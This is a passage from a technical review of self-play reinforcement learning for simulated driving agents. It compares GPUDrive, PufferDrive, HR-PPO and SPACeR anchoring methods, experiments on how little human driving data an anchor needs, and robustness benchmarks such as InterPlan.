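After 15 hours of training on 1,000 scenes, the cars reached 95% of their goals. They could have reached at most about 98%, because map errors made the rest unreachable. One typical error marked the exit of a car park as an impassable road edge. Kazemkhani and colleagues describe their drivers as "extremely aggressive" about reaching goals and suggest using them as unusual traffic to test other systems.

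The setup encourages this aggression. Discounting favours hurrying, and a car disappears when it reaches its goal, so it never has to slow down for whatever lies beyond. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) adds that the road empties as cars arrive, which makes each scene easier towards the end.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), Cornelisse and colleagues used GPUDrive to test whether training on more scenes would make self-play drivers reliable. Their network had only about 50,000 parameters and no memory. A car received +1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 each time it hit something or left the road, and it could continue after a crash. Training took 24 hours on one GPU. With 10,000 or more training scenes, the policy did about as well on unseen scenes as on the scenes it had trained on.

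In the unseen scenes, the cars reached 99.8% of their goals, while 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. These averages include many cars that start right beside their goals and only have to stay put. Without those cars, 99.40% of goals were reached, 0.5% of cars collided and 0.6% left the road. Since a scene lasts nine seconds, a 0.5% collision rate means one crash per half hour of driving, far more often than people crash. At least one car failed in about 9% of the scenes. This is a problem when the cars serve as background traffic, because an unintended crash can be mistaken for a finding about the system under test.

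The failures were concentrated in unusual places. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates, and large vehicles had trouble with tight corners and narrow entries. When the team altered 13 scenes so that 27 cars had their goals behind them, the share of goals reached fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fewer than 2% of recorded cars make a U-turn or reverse, and most of those that reverse are only leaving a parking space. After 15 minutes of further training on the same 13 scenes, the cars reached every goal. This shows that the policy can learn a new manoeuvre quickly, but not that it could then turn around on other streets.

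Copies of the policy drove all the cars in these tests, and Cornelisse and colleagues say it is unclear how closely their drivers resemble real ones. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, choosing GPUDrive scenes adaptively brought the policy to 99% success a billion steps earlier than choosing at random and cut training time by 77%, but higher reward did not necessarily mean more realistic driving. One of the paper's selection methods ranks scenes by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cars that reach their goals, so a scene where half succeed scores 0.25 and one where 99% succeed scores about 0.01.

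### PufferDrive

GPUDrive's best speed, 2.3 million steps a second, includes steps for every road user in the scene, even parked cars. Training was much slower. In *PufferDrive 2.0*, Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a successor they rebuilt around PufferLib, a software library for fast reinforcement learning. They compared three generations of simulator on the same consumer GPU, counting only steps a policy can learn from.

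| Simulator | Training steps per second | Time until cars reach 80% of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2,000 | about 48 hours |
| GPUDrive | 50,000 | about 1.7 hours |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | about 4 minutes |

With PufferDrive, training on 10,000 Waymo scenes takes about 15 minutes instead of 24 hours. Faster simulation explains only part of the speedup. At 300,000 steps a second, PufferDrive runs 270 million steps in 15 minutes, while the scaling study used 2 billion, so the new training method must also need only about a seventh as much experience.

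PufferDrive 2.0 has built-in tests for WOSAC realism and for driving among replayed human traffic. A browser demo lets visitors drive among the trained cars with a keyboard, though the developers report no measurements from it. Traffic lights and overpasses were planned for the next version.

### A penalty for departing from an anchor

Regularized self-play uses recorded human driving to influence how the new policy drives. Researchers first fit an anchor policy to the recordings, usually by behavioural cloning, and freeze it. They then train a new policy from scratch by self-play, adding a penalty at each observation for the difference between the new policy's action probabilities and the anchor's.

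The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With τ for the anchor and π for the policy in training, the divergence from anchor to policy is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The divergence from the anchor τ to the policy π is zero when both give every action the same probability and positive otherwise. Swapping τ and π gives the divergence from policy to anchor, which is generally a different number.

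Suppose that at some junction the anchor waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1, while the policy does each half the time. Then

- from anchor to policy: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37
- from policy to anchor: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

The difference is clearer with a second policy that waits 99.9% of the time. The divergence from anchor to policy is again 0.37, because the policy almost never does something the anchor does one time in ten. The divergence from policy to anchor is only 0.10, because the policy nearly always does what the anchor usually does.

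Penalizing the divergence from anchor to policy pushes the policy to keep every option that people use. Penalizing the reverse divergence, from policy to anchor, discourages actions that people rarely take but lets the policy drop some of the human options.

The penalty then becomes part of the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$$

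The weight λ sets the strength of the anchor. Two conventions can earn the same reward, as they do in the merge game, so even a small weight may be enough to steer training towards the human one.

### Human-regularized PPO

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues had already used a penalty of this kind in Diplomacy. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) applied it to self-play for driving in a method called human-regularized PPO (HR-PPO), which penalizes the divergence from anchor to policy. The experiments ran in Nocturne, as GPUDrive only came out later that year. Nocturne's speed limited them to 200 training scenes and 140 million steps, and each run still took about five days.

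The anchor learned from 30 minutes of driving, with one nine-second trajectory from each training scene. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used only the cars that carried the recording equipment, because their positions were recorded more accurately than those of surrounding cars. The anchor matched 97% to 99% of the recorded actions in an open-loop test but reached only about half of its goals in a closed loop.

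The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A car that crashed or left the road disappeared, so it could no longer earn the reward. Cornelisse and Vinitsky left out rewards for keeping safe distances and following traffic rules to see whether the anchor could produce these habits. They tried nine values of λ and got the best results with 0.06.

The table compares four policies, first with copies of the policy driving every car and then with the policy driving one car among replayed human drivers. The last policy was trained with the same penalty, but as the only policy-driven car among replayed human drivers instead of by self-play.

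| Policy | Goals, among copies | Collisions, among copies | Collisions, among replayed people | Collisions, among replayed people in unseen scenes | Goals, among replayed people in unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 50.2% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play | 93.4% | 4.0% | 24.2% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| HR-PPO | 93.4% | 3.0% | 10.1% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Anchored, without self-play | 80.2% | 9.9% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 72.7% |

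When driving among copies of themselves, ordinary self-play and HR-PPO policies performed almost the same. When replayed human drivers replaced the copies, the collision rate of ordinary self-play rose sixfold, to 24.2%, while HR-PPO's rose to 10.1%. The difference was larger among cars whose path crossed at least one other car's. In these cases, ordinary self-play collided 40% to 65% of the time, while HR-PPO's collision rate was 5 to 8 percentage points higher than among copies. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the difference to HR-PPO driving more like the recorded humans and leaving larger gaps between cars.

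HR-PPO also drove more like the recorded human drivers. Its speed differed from theirs by 1.82 m/s on average, compared with 5.07 m/s for ordinary self-play. Its deviation from the recorded trajectory was 0.54, compared with 1.32 for self-play. As printed, the formula for this deviation does not give an average distance in metres, because it divides by the number of steps outside the square root. If the values were calculated that way, they would correspond to typical distances of about 5 metres for HR-PPO and 12 metres for self-play over a full eight-second scene.

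The results with replayed human drivers are partly circular, though. Recorded cars almost never hit each other, so a car that stays close to its own recorded trajectory will avoid most collisions, whether or not it can respond to other cars. A policy that drives 5 m/s faster or slower than the original driver reaches crossings at unexpected times, and replayed drivers cannot adapt to that as real ones might have. Some of HR-PPO's advantage therefore comes from being in the expected place at the expected time. That is useful on a real road too, but it is a different skill from negotiating with another driver.

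Self-play itself had mixed results. Among replayed human drivers, HR-PPO reached more goals than a policy trained as the only learning car among them, but it collided more often (14.7% against 11.4% in unseen scenes). The anchor's collision rate in those scenes was as low as HR-PPO's, but this is misleading because 19% of the anchor's cars left the road and disappeared before they could hit anyone.

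The penalty also made performance slightly worse. In ten further runs of each method on 50 scenes, with each policy driving among copies of itself, HR-PPO reached 91.1% of its goals, compared with 93.6% for ordinary self-play, and collided more often (5.0% against 3.3%). The near-identical results in the table come from single runs, so they probably overstate HR-PPO's relative performance slightly.

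Cornelisse and Vinitsky examined 200 scenes with replayed human drivers and found that their policies failed in 6% of the training scenes and 21% of the unseen ones. About 35% of the failures came from not anticipating what a recorded driver would do, another 35% from errors in the data or simulator, and 25% from sharp turns. They expected more scenes and longer training to help, since the policies were still improving when training stopped.

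They also question, on theoretical grounds, whether a KL penalty can make up for an incomplete reward. In Diplomacy the true reward is known, so the penalty only has to choose among good strategies. In driving, nobody has written down everything that people care about, so the penalty has to supply what the reward leaves out.

### SPACeR and a larger reference model

In SPACeR, Chang and colleagues replaced the small anchor with a much stronger model of traffic. This "tokenized" model selects each road user's next short movement from a fixed list of 200, roughly as a language model predicts text. It has 3.2 million parameters and learned from about 500,000 Waymo scenes. Further closed-loop training, called CAT-K, made it more stable.

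This reference model receives the whole scene and its history, while the driving policy observes only what is within 50 metres at the current moment. During training, the reference therefore guides the policy using information the policy cannot observe, and the policy has to approximate that guidance from its limited view. The reference also gives a separate set of probabilities for every car at every step. This helps identify which car's action caused a crash, a common difficulty when training many cars together.

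SPACeR adds two terms to ordinary PPO. One is a reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability under the reference. The other is a KL penalty, and here the divergence runs from policy to reference, the opposite of HR-PPO's. The two terms are closely related:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\tau(a)\;-\;H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

The first part is the average likelihood reward with its sign reversed. The second is the entropy *H*, which measures how varied the policy's choices are. Minimizing the KL penalty therefore favors both likely human actions and variety. In the earlier example, a policy trained on likelihood alone would always wait, because waiting is the most probable human action, while one trained on the KL penalty alone would wait 90% of the time, as people do.

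The experimental results are consistent with the algebra. With the likelihood reward alone, the policy's choices became less varied during training, and its WOSAC realism score was about the same as that of plain self-play (0.69 against 0.70). With the KL penalty alone, the score rose to 0.73. It was 0.74 when the reward for reaching goals was also removed, leaving only the KL penalty and the penalties for crashing or leaving the road. Adding the likelihood reward to this last setup made no difference.

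Chang and colleagues trained on 10,000 scenes in GPUDrive for a billion steps, which took one to two days on a single GPU. The main comparison covers vehicles only. The last column gives the distance in metres between the recorded trajectory and the closest of 32 simulated attempts.

| Method | Realism | Motion component | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.710 | 0.327 | 12.7 |
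| HR-PPO, as rebuilt for this test | 0.716 | 0.341 | 12.3 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 4.1 |
| SMART (imitation) | 0.720 | 0.450 | 1.8 |
| CAT-K (imitation, used as SPACeR's reference) | 0.766 | 0.490 | 1.5 |

These scores are not on the same scale as GIGAFLOW's 0.619, since recorded human driving scores only 0.722 on that scale. In the table, SPACeR closes a little over half of the realism gap between plain self-play and CAT-K. Its cars also collide and leave the road less often than those of the imitation models CAT-K (6% collision rate, 9% off-road rate) and SMART (17% and 13%).

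The finished policy also takes little compute to run, because it no longer needs the reference. It has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth of CAT-K's, and simulates 212 scenes a second on one GPU, compared with 22.5 for the imitation models. Training takes more compute. Training the reference beforehand took 16 GPUs, and self-play with a reference ran at about half its usual speed because the reference takes up memory.

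HR-PPO's poor results call for some caution. Chang and colleagues rebuilt it with SPACeR's actions and an anchor trained on the full dataset, which gave it far more human data than the original. But training became unstable unless they kept the penalty weight at 0.01, while SPACeR trained stably with weights up to 1. The penalty therefore kept HR-PPO only weakly tied to its anchor. The result suggests that a better reference allows a stronger penalty, but it doesn't rule out small cloned anchors, and Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) later got much better results with one.

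According to the same 2026 paper, pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded trajectories during training in SPACeR's main experiments. The policy therefore learned partly among real human behaviour, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reference. Plain self-play presumably had the same advantage in that comparison, so the recorded trajectories do not explain SPACeR's lead over it.

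SPACeR also worked when the policy controlled pedestrians and cyclists. Their realism score rose from 0.648 with plain self-play to 0.729 with SPACeR, but dropped to 0.607 without the KL penalty. WOSAC doesn't measure whether pedestrians use pavements and crosswalks, so these scores leave out much of what makes walking look human.

The realism score is also flawed for cars. In one scene, a recorded car turned into a car park and the SPACeR car drove straight on. It stayed on the road but received a low map score because it had not copied the turn.

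One intended use of such drivers is as traffic for testing other systems. Chang and colleagues scored a range of driving programs in traffic made up of replayed human drivers, CAT-K cars or SPACeR cars. Scores in SPACeR traffic correlated less with the replay scores than scores in CAT-K traffic did, which the team takes as a sign that SPACeR cars react more. They may be right, but random noise in the scores would also lower the correlation. The videos of SPACeR cars responding to others are more direct evidence, though they cover only a few cases.

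### Does an anchor confine the driver?

Wu and colleagues, whose TerraZero policy uses no human demonstrations, object that HR-PPO "tethers behavior to the logged demonstration distribution" instead of letting self-play explore beyond it. Most recorded driving is routine. In an emergency, the best response may be something no recorded driver did, and a penalty for unusual actions could discourage it. They also consider it a drawback that SPACeR, which several of them helped develop, needs a separate reference model. They report that their own policy is competitive with SPACeR on WOSAC realism.

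The main reply is that anchored policies become much better than their anchors. HR-PPO reached 93% of its goals, while its anchor reached 50%. It also avoided many of the anchor's mistakes. In Nocturne, replaying the recorded actions took more than 12% of cars off the road, because the simulator's actions are coarse and the recordings are noisy. Only 2% to 4% of HR-PPO cars left the road. Chang and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced SPACeR's reference with one a tenth of the size. The small reference scored only 0.636 for realism, but the policy trained with it scored 0.732. They call the reference a "soft prior", a starting preference that experience can override.

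How easily experience can override it depends on the direction of the divergence. The last two columns show how often the best policy would go in a single choice between waiting and going, with the penalty weighted at 0.1 relative to the reward.

| How often the anchor goes | Extra reward for going | Penalty from anchor to policy (HR-PPO) | Penalty from policy to anchor (SPACeR) |
|---|---|---|---|
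| 10% | 0.1 | 32% | 23% |
| 10% | 1 | 91% | 99.96% |
| One time in a million | 1 | 90% | 2% |

When little is at stake, both policies stay fairly close to human behavior. When going is worth one point more than waiting and people sometimes go, both policies go nearly every time. The last row resembles an emergency, in which the right action almost never appears in the recordings. HR-PPO's penalty still lets the policy take that action nine times out of ten, while SPACeR's nearly rules it out. The weakness of HR-PPO's penalty is that the policy still waits one time in ten, even if waiting is disastrous.

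The objection has some force, and it has more against SPACeR's form of the penalty if the reference gives the necessary action almost no probability. A large model trained on 500,000 scenes should do this less often than a small cloned one. Chang and colleagues met an extreme case of this problem when they combined the policy-to-anchor penalty with a cloned anchor and ordinary steering and acceleration. They had to stop the anchor's probabilities from falling below 10⁻²⁰ to keep training stable.

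An anchor would do less harm if it spread its probability over many actions in unfamiliar situations. HR-PPO's anchor hardly did this. Its uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 1.1 equally likely actions on familiar scenes and about 1.3 on cars or scenes outside its training data, out of 651 possible actions. Those were ordinary scenes, but the results give little reason to expect the anchor to be less certain in an emergency.

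The policies also pick up some of the anchor's faults. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that cars left the road more often as the penalty grew stronger, because the anchor often did. Their tests, like those of Chang and colleagues, used recorded everyday traffic. The results show that an anchored driver can improve on its anchor in routine driving, but the tests hardly cover the emergencies that the objection is about. In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues still listed as open questions how much the result depends on the anchor's quality and how self-play corrects the anchor's mistakes.

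## How little human data is enough

The anchor in human-regularized PPO was trained on 200 recorded trajectories, while SPACeR's reference model was trained on about 500,000 scenes. Neither study systematically varied the amount of data, so it remained unclear how much human driving an anchor needs. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained the same self-play driver without an anchor and with anchors fitted to 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of human driving.

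### Five amounts of human driving

The reward was again +1 for arriving and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. Unlike GIGAFLOW's reward, it had no terms for lanes or comfort, so any difference in driving style between the policies had to come from the anchor.

The team fitted the anchors and applied the penalty much as in human-regularized PPO. The 30 minutes of human data again consisted of 200 nine-second clips, with one trajectory per scene. Self-play then ran for 20 billion steps, which is about 63 years of driving and 140 times as many steps as in the earlier study. This took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The policy controlled every road user in the training scenes, including pedestrians and cyclists, so none of them replayed a recorded trajectory.

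In the main test, the policy drove one car while the other road users followed their recorded human paths, in 10,000 scenes it had not trained on. For comparison, the team also tested CAT-K, the imitation model that SPACeR used as its reference. CAT-K had trained on all 500,000 Waymo training scenes, which cover 52 days of driving, 2,500 times as much as the 30-minute anchor.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
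|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-play only) | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days (CAT-K, no self-play) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, the at-fault collision rate was a third of the self-play rate and less than half of CAT-K's. Sixty times more data did not clearly change this rate further. CAT-K's low figure in the last column is less informative, because models of this kind normally continue a scene without being given a car's destination.

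The anchored driver is still far from safe. It had an at-fault collision in 0.7% of its drives, which averaged about 6.4 seconds, so it had roughly one every 15 minutes of driving.

### What the anchor made worse

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data hardly changed the share of cars that arrived without a collision or road departure (96.7% against 96.8%). The anchor prevented some collisions, but more cars left the road. The paper's opening chart shows a larger improvement, from 97.9% to 99.4%, because it subtracts only at-fault collisions, not road departures, from the share of completed drives.

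Some of those departures may come from the recordings. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human trajectories in their simulator, 0.8% of the cars left the road, and rounding the actions to the simulator's fixed steps raised this to 1.2%. The anchored drivers left the road at similar rates, between 1.1% and 1.4%. A policy that learns to drive as near the road edge as people do will also encounter the same small errors in the map.

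Collisions in which the policy was not at fault also became more common, rising from 0.6% without an anchor to 1.3% with 30 minutes and 2.5% with 10 minutes. Anchored drivers are slower, and a replayed car behind them can't brake. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on four camera-based driving systems, comparing replayed traffic with cars that brake when something blocks their path. Replay inflated the overall collision rate but undercounted the collisions that the tested car caused. The at-fault rate is therefore the better measure here, though it may be somewhat too low.

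Ten minutes was too little. At-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose above the level of plain self-play, and fewer cars arrived without trouble. The anchors' own results suggest why:

| Human driving | Prediction error on unseen scenes (log loss) | Anchor reaches the goal cleanly | Self-play policy with this anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15.7 | 24.2% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 5.3 | 37.1% | 96.8% |
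| 3 hours | 1.6 | 53.8% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.3 | 66.6% | 97.6% |

Log loss is especially high when a model gives almost no probability to what happened. The 10-minute anchor was evidently often confident and wrong, and the penalty pulls the policy towards its anchor even when the anchor is wrong.

With at least 30 minutes of human driving data, the anchor's quality mattered surprisingly little. The 30-minute anchor failed in 63% of scenes, but the policy trained with it failed in only 3%. Self-play can apparently supply the skill as long as the anchor roughly captures how people drive. The published settings list a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the result would change with a different half hour of driving.

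### Less hurry

The clearest change was in pace. Drives took 3.8 seconds on average without the anchor and 6.4 seconds with it. The goal is the last position in a recording of up to nine seconds, so even the anchored driver was probably faster than the person it replaced.

The reward encourages this hurry because it is discounted by a factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second. Arriving after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.68 points, while arriving after 6.4 seconds is worth 0.53. Suppose a crash brings a 1-point penalty at the moment the car would have arrived, and the car also loses the reward for reaching the goal. The faster drive is still the better choice even if it adds 11 percentage points to the risk of crashing.

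The driver might have hurried less under a different set-up, even without human data. Rewards lose half their value in 7 seconds here, compared with about three and a half minutes in GIGAFLOW. The simulator also allowed acceleration of up to 8 m/s², more than three times GIGAFLOW's usual maximum, and the reward didn't penalize it. The experiment shows that 30 minutes of human driving can correct a very plain reward, but not that an anchored driver is better than one with a carefully designed reward, because the team didn't test a GIGAFLOW-style driver in the same scenes.

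The policies differed from the recorded drivers mostly in timing. Without an anchor, the car was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver along the route, but only 2.4 metres to the side. The anchor reduced these distances to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. In the videos, Cornelisse and colleagues saw the anchored driver keep longer following distances, avoid cutting in and yield at junctions, while the unanchored driver sped through gaps and swerved around replayed cars. They did not measure following distance or yielding, so the evidence that the anchored driver is more considerate is weaker than the evidence that it is slower.

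### Why the most realistic model is not the safest

On the WOSAC realism score, plain self-play scored 0.680, and the driver anchored with 30 minutes of human data scored 0.725. More human data did not raise the score further. CAT-K scored highest, at 0.755, but had more than twice the at-fault collision rate of the anchored driver.

One reason is that the score rewards systems for matching the rates of collisions and road departures in the recordings. These make up half of the score, as Cornelisse, the experiment's lead author, had explained earlier in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. Among the road users that Waymo marks for prediction, 4.2% of recorded trajectories contain a collision and 16.3% leave the road. Nearly all of these collisions must be labelling errors, since the recordings show normal driving.

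Cornelisse then scored a hypothetical perfect driver that followed every human path exactly but never collided or left the road. It received only 0.72. CAT-K scored higher, at 0.755, but on a different set of scenes. The score also records only whether a collision happened in a simulated run, so one light touch counts as much as ten crashes.

The other reason is that in WOSAC the model controls every car, including the one that would be under test in practice. The cars can avoid each other partly because each moves as the model predicts. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage with 2,636 scenes in which the tested car departs from its recorded path, for example by turning another way or stopping, and the traffic model has to respond. Traffic that only replays its recorded paths hits the tested car in 83% of these scenes.

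When CAT-K controlled all the cars, including the tested one, its traffic caused about one collision with the tested car per 100 scenes. When the tested car followed its own path, the figure rose to 14. CAT-K was more realistic than SMART, the model it builds on, but reacted no better (0.1426 collisions per scene against 0.1419). Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can't easily learn to react by fitting recordings, because recordings never show what people would have done if the car had behaved differently. Self-play lets a policy experience how other drivers respond when it changes its behavior, though those drivers are copies of the policy instead of people.

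### Training against the recordings

Cornelisse and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train policies directly among replayed human drivers. In that traffic, these policies did better than any trained by self-play, with at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes. The rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when copies of the same policy drove all the cars. Self-play policies trained with at least 30 minutes of human data had collisions of any kind in at most 0.2% of cases when driving among their own copies.

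The researchers take this as a sign that training with partners that react and keep changing makes a driving policy more robust. When a policy trains only on recordings, the other drivers don't respond to its actions.

But each kind of driver did best in the traffic it had trained in, which would also happen if neither were more robust in general. A fairer test would put both in traffic new to them. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of partners that change during training from that of partners that merely react, since a fixed set of reactive drivers might have worked as well. Drivers trained by plain self-play collided in 1.0% of cases among their own copies, about the same as the replay-trained drivers, so changing partners did not produce the lowest collision rates without the anchor.

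Neither Fu and colleagues nor *DriveZero* found a clear advantage in training among reactive partners, so these earlier results do not settle the question either.

### Two hundred harder scenes

Many Waymo scenes require little interaction, so Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 of their 10,000 test scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed other paths most often. They ran each policy ten times per scene, using both replayed human trajectories and IDM cars that follow lane centres.

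| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, replayed people | At-fault collisions, IDM cars | Reached the goal cleanly, replayed people | Reached the goal cleanly, IDM cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% | 92.3% | 88.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 94.9% | 90.8% |
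| 52 days (CAT-K) | 2.7% | not tested | 43.3% | not tested |

In scenes with replayed human behavior, the anchored drivers with at least 30 minutes of data were at fault in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs, three to four times as often as in ordinary scenes. They still did much better than plain self-play. Their advantage over CAT-K, which the paper says they kept, held only for reaching the goal. The 30-minute driver and CAT-K had practically equal rates of at-fault collisions.

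Some of these collisions were nearly unavoidable because a replayed car cut abruptly into the lane. Others probably result from too little practice at difficult coordination. The researchers suggest several remedies, including training more often on scenes with large advantages, hiding the other traffic from some of the cars, as GIGAFLOW does, and sometimes letting the anchor drive the other cars.

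Thirty minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions by almost half in replayed human traffic but by only about a quarter in IDM traffic, where the share of clean arrivals did not improve. For drivers trained on 10,000 scenes instead of 50,000, the at-fault rate in IDM traffic was slightly higher with the 30-minute anchor than without one (3.5% against 3.2%). This fits the earlier concern that anchored drivers avoid replayed cars partly by being where the recorded driver was, which does not help when the other cars no longer follow the recording.

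It could also mean that IDM traffic is a poor test of human compatibility. Peng and colleagues replayed the recorded human's drive in nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic. The drive scored 94.3 among cars controlled by a model learned from data, but only 75.9 among IDM cars. If human driving does badly in this traffic, we shouldn't expect a policy to do much better by learning to drive more like people.

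BehaviorBench, the test Wei and colleagues used for their self-play policy, covers more possibilities by running the same driver in eight kinds of traffic, though all eight are simulated.

### How hard the collisions were

A low collision rate is less reassuring if the remaining crashes are violent. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by how much a collision changes the car's own speed, which predicts the risk of injury to the people inside:

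$$\Delta v=\frac{m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{own}}+m_{\text{other}}}\,(1+e)\,u$$

Here *m* is mass, *u* is the speed at which the two road users close on each other, and *e* = 0.1 accounts for a slight rebound. If a car hits an identical stationary car at 10 m/s, its speed changes by 5.5 m/s. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at the same speed, the car's speed changes by only 0.5 m/s, barely above the threshold for cosmetic damage. The measure therefore captures little of the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

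In interactive scenes with replayed people, the share of at-fault collisions above 15 mph (6.7 m/s), where serious injury becomes much more likely, was 14.3% without an anchor and 7.5% with one. The worst collision fell from 13.7 to 8.1 m/s. About 55% of at-fault collisions exceeded 5 mph in both cases, so the difference was confined to the most violent crashes.

These percentages represent 13 of 91 collisions and 4 of 53, too few to establish that a typical collision became less severe. Another version of the paper gives 23.3% and 2.0%, the latter only about one collision. The published averages are also slightly inconsistent with the shares, which imply an average of at least 1.75 m/s for the anchored driver rather than the reported 1.71. A safer conclusion is that severe collisions became rarer, partly because there were fewer collisions altogether.

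### The recordings behind the 30 minutes

The 30 minutes include only the driving that the anchor imitated. Self-play also took its maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, totaling 125 hours. Cornelisse and colleagues call this information metadata and varied its amount separately. The table shows the policies' at-fault collisions when driving among replayed people in the 200 hard scenes.

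| Scenes used for self-play | Total length of those recordings | No anchor | 30-minute anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 seconds | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 15 minutes | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 hours | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 25 hours | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 125 hours | 4.9% | 2.6% |

The anchor helped at every training-set size, cutting at-fault collisions by a fifth to a half. But going from 100 to 10,000 scenes cut them about sevenfold, with or without the anchor. In the ordinary test scenes, the at-fault collision rate with a 30-minute anchor was 14% after training on 10 scenes and 0.7% after training on 50,000. Half an hour of demonstrations is therefore enough only if the policy has also trained on thousands of different scenes.

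Metadata takes less work to collect than demonstrations because nobody has to reconstruct what a driver did at each moment. It still contains some human behaviour. A driver's goal shows which way they went and how far they got in nine seconds, and the starting positions show how closely people follow each other.

The 30 minutes of data were also unusually varied because they came from 200 separate scenes in a very large collection. Half an hour of continuous driving by one person would cover far fewer situations. Cornelisse and colleagues say their method replaces reward design with about an hour of data collection. An hour is realistic for a team that already has the maps and traffic recordings, but a team starting from nothing would need to collect much more.

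GIGAFLOW shows that self-play can also work with random starts and goals on synthetic maps. Combining such scenes with a 30-minute anchor of human driving would test whether those 30 minutes are enough without the other 125 hours of recordings.

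## Self-play with mixed traffic, real cities and camera input

Half an hour of demonstrations can change how a self-play policy drives, but it does not prepare the policy for construction sites, lorries with trailers or driving from camera input. Several teams worked on these problems in 2026. Most of their tests measure robustness, and a few measure similarity to recorded human driving.

### Real streets with scripted hazards

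Wu and colleagues at Applied Intuition, a vehicle-software company, built TerraZero around real road maps, whereas GIGAFLOW used synthetic towns. The maps come from Waymo's recordings, nuPlan's four cities and five CARLA towns. The reported policies are not trained on the recorded drivers' behavior. TerraZero places cars on the lanes at random and gives each a goal further along the lane network. It hides the goal for 30% of vehicles, so the policy also has to drive sensibly without a destination.

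The learning cars share these streets with scripted road users. Some scripted cars follow IDM in a cautious, normal or assertive style and may switch style partway through. Others compare several possible paths before each move, much as PDM-Closed does. The streets also contain parked buses, groups of crashed cars, lanes closed by traffic cones, and pedestrians who cross in groups or walk out between junctions. Each type of road user moves differently. For example, a pedestrian can turn on the spot, while a truck's motion depends on the sideways forces on its tyres. None of the scripted road users gains from a crash, so TerraZero has no explicit adversary. Like GIGAFLOW's impaired cars, these road users stop the policy from relying on everyone else driving as it does.

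TerraZero penalizes running red lights and stop signs. At a stop sign, a car has to stay below a set speed for a randomly chosen time before it may go. But TerraZero's rules do not cover which of two cars should yield, so the cars still have to learn that convention through self-play.

### Rare situations

InterPlan is a benchmark of rare situations that modifies nuPlan scenes to include accident sites, jaywalkers, construction zones or overtaking with oncoming traffic. It keeps nuPlan's scoring and reactive traffic, so it tests robustness. The official set has 80 scenes, and a larger set has 335.

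The TerraZero policy tested on InterPlan had learned to control only vehicles. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same team, tested a policy that had learned to control cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, with separate rewards and ways of moving for each.

| Planner | 80 scenes | 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | 70.87 | 71.31 |
| SHRED | 67.50 | 70.14 |
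| SHRED, only cars learn | 54.19 | 66.65 |
| SPDM (rules, 60 candidate paths) | 63.66 | not reported |
| Language model with PDM-Closed as fallback | 53 | not reported |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | not reported |
| Flow Planner (imitation) | not reported | 61.82 |

TerraZero leads in both columns with the same policy that scored 94.19 on Val14. Wu and colleagues stress that SPDM, a relative of PDM-Closed, needs different settings for the two tests. With 15 candidate paths, it scores 92.28 on Val14 but only 42 on InterPlan. The criticism is fair for the 15-path version, but the 60-path version scores only 0.7 points lower on Val14.

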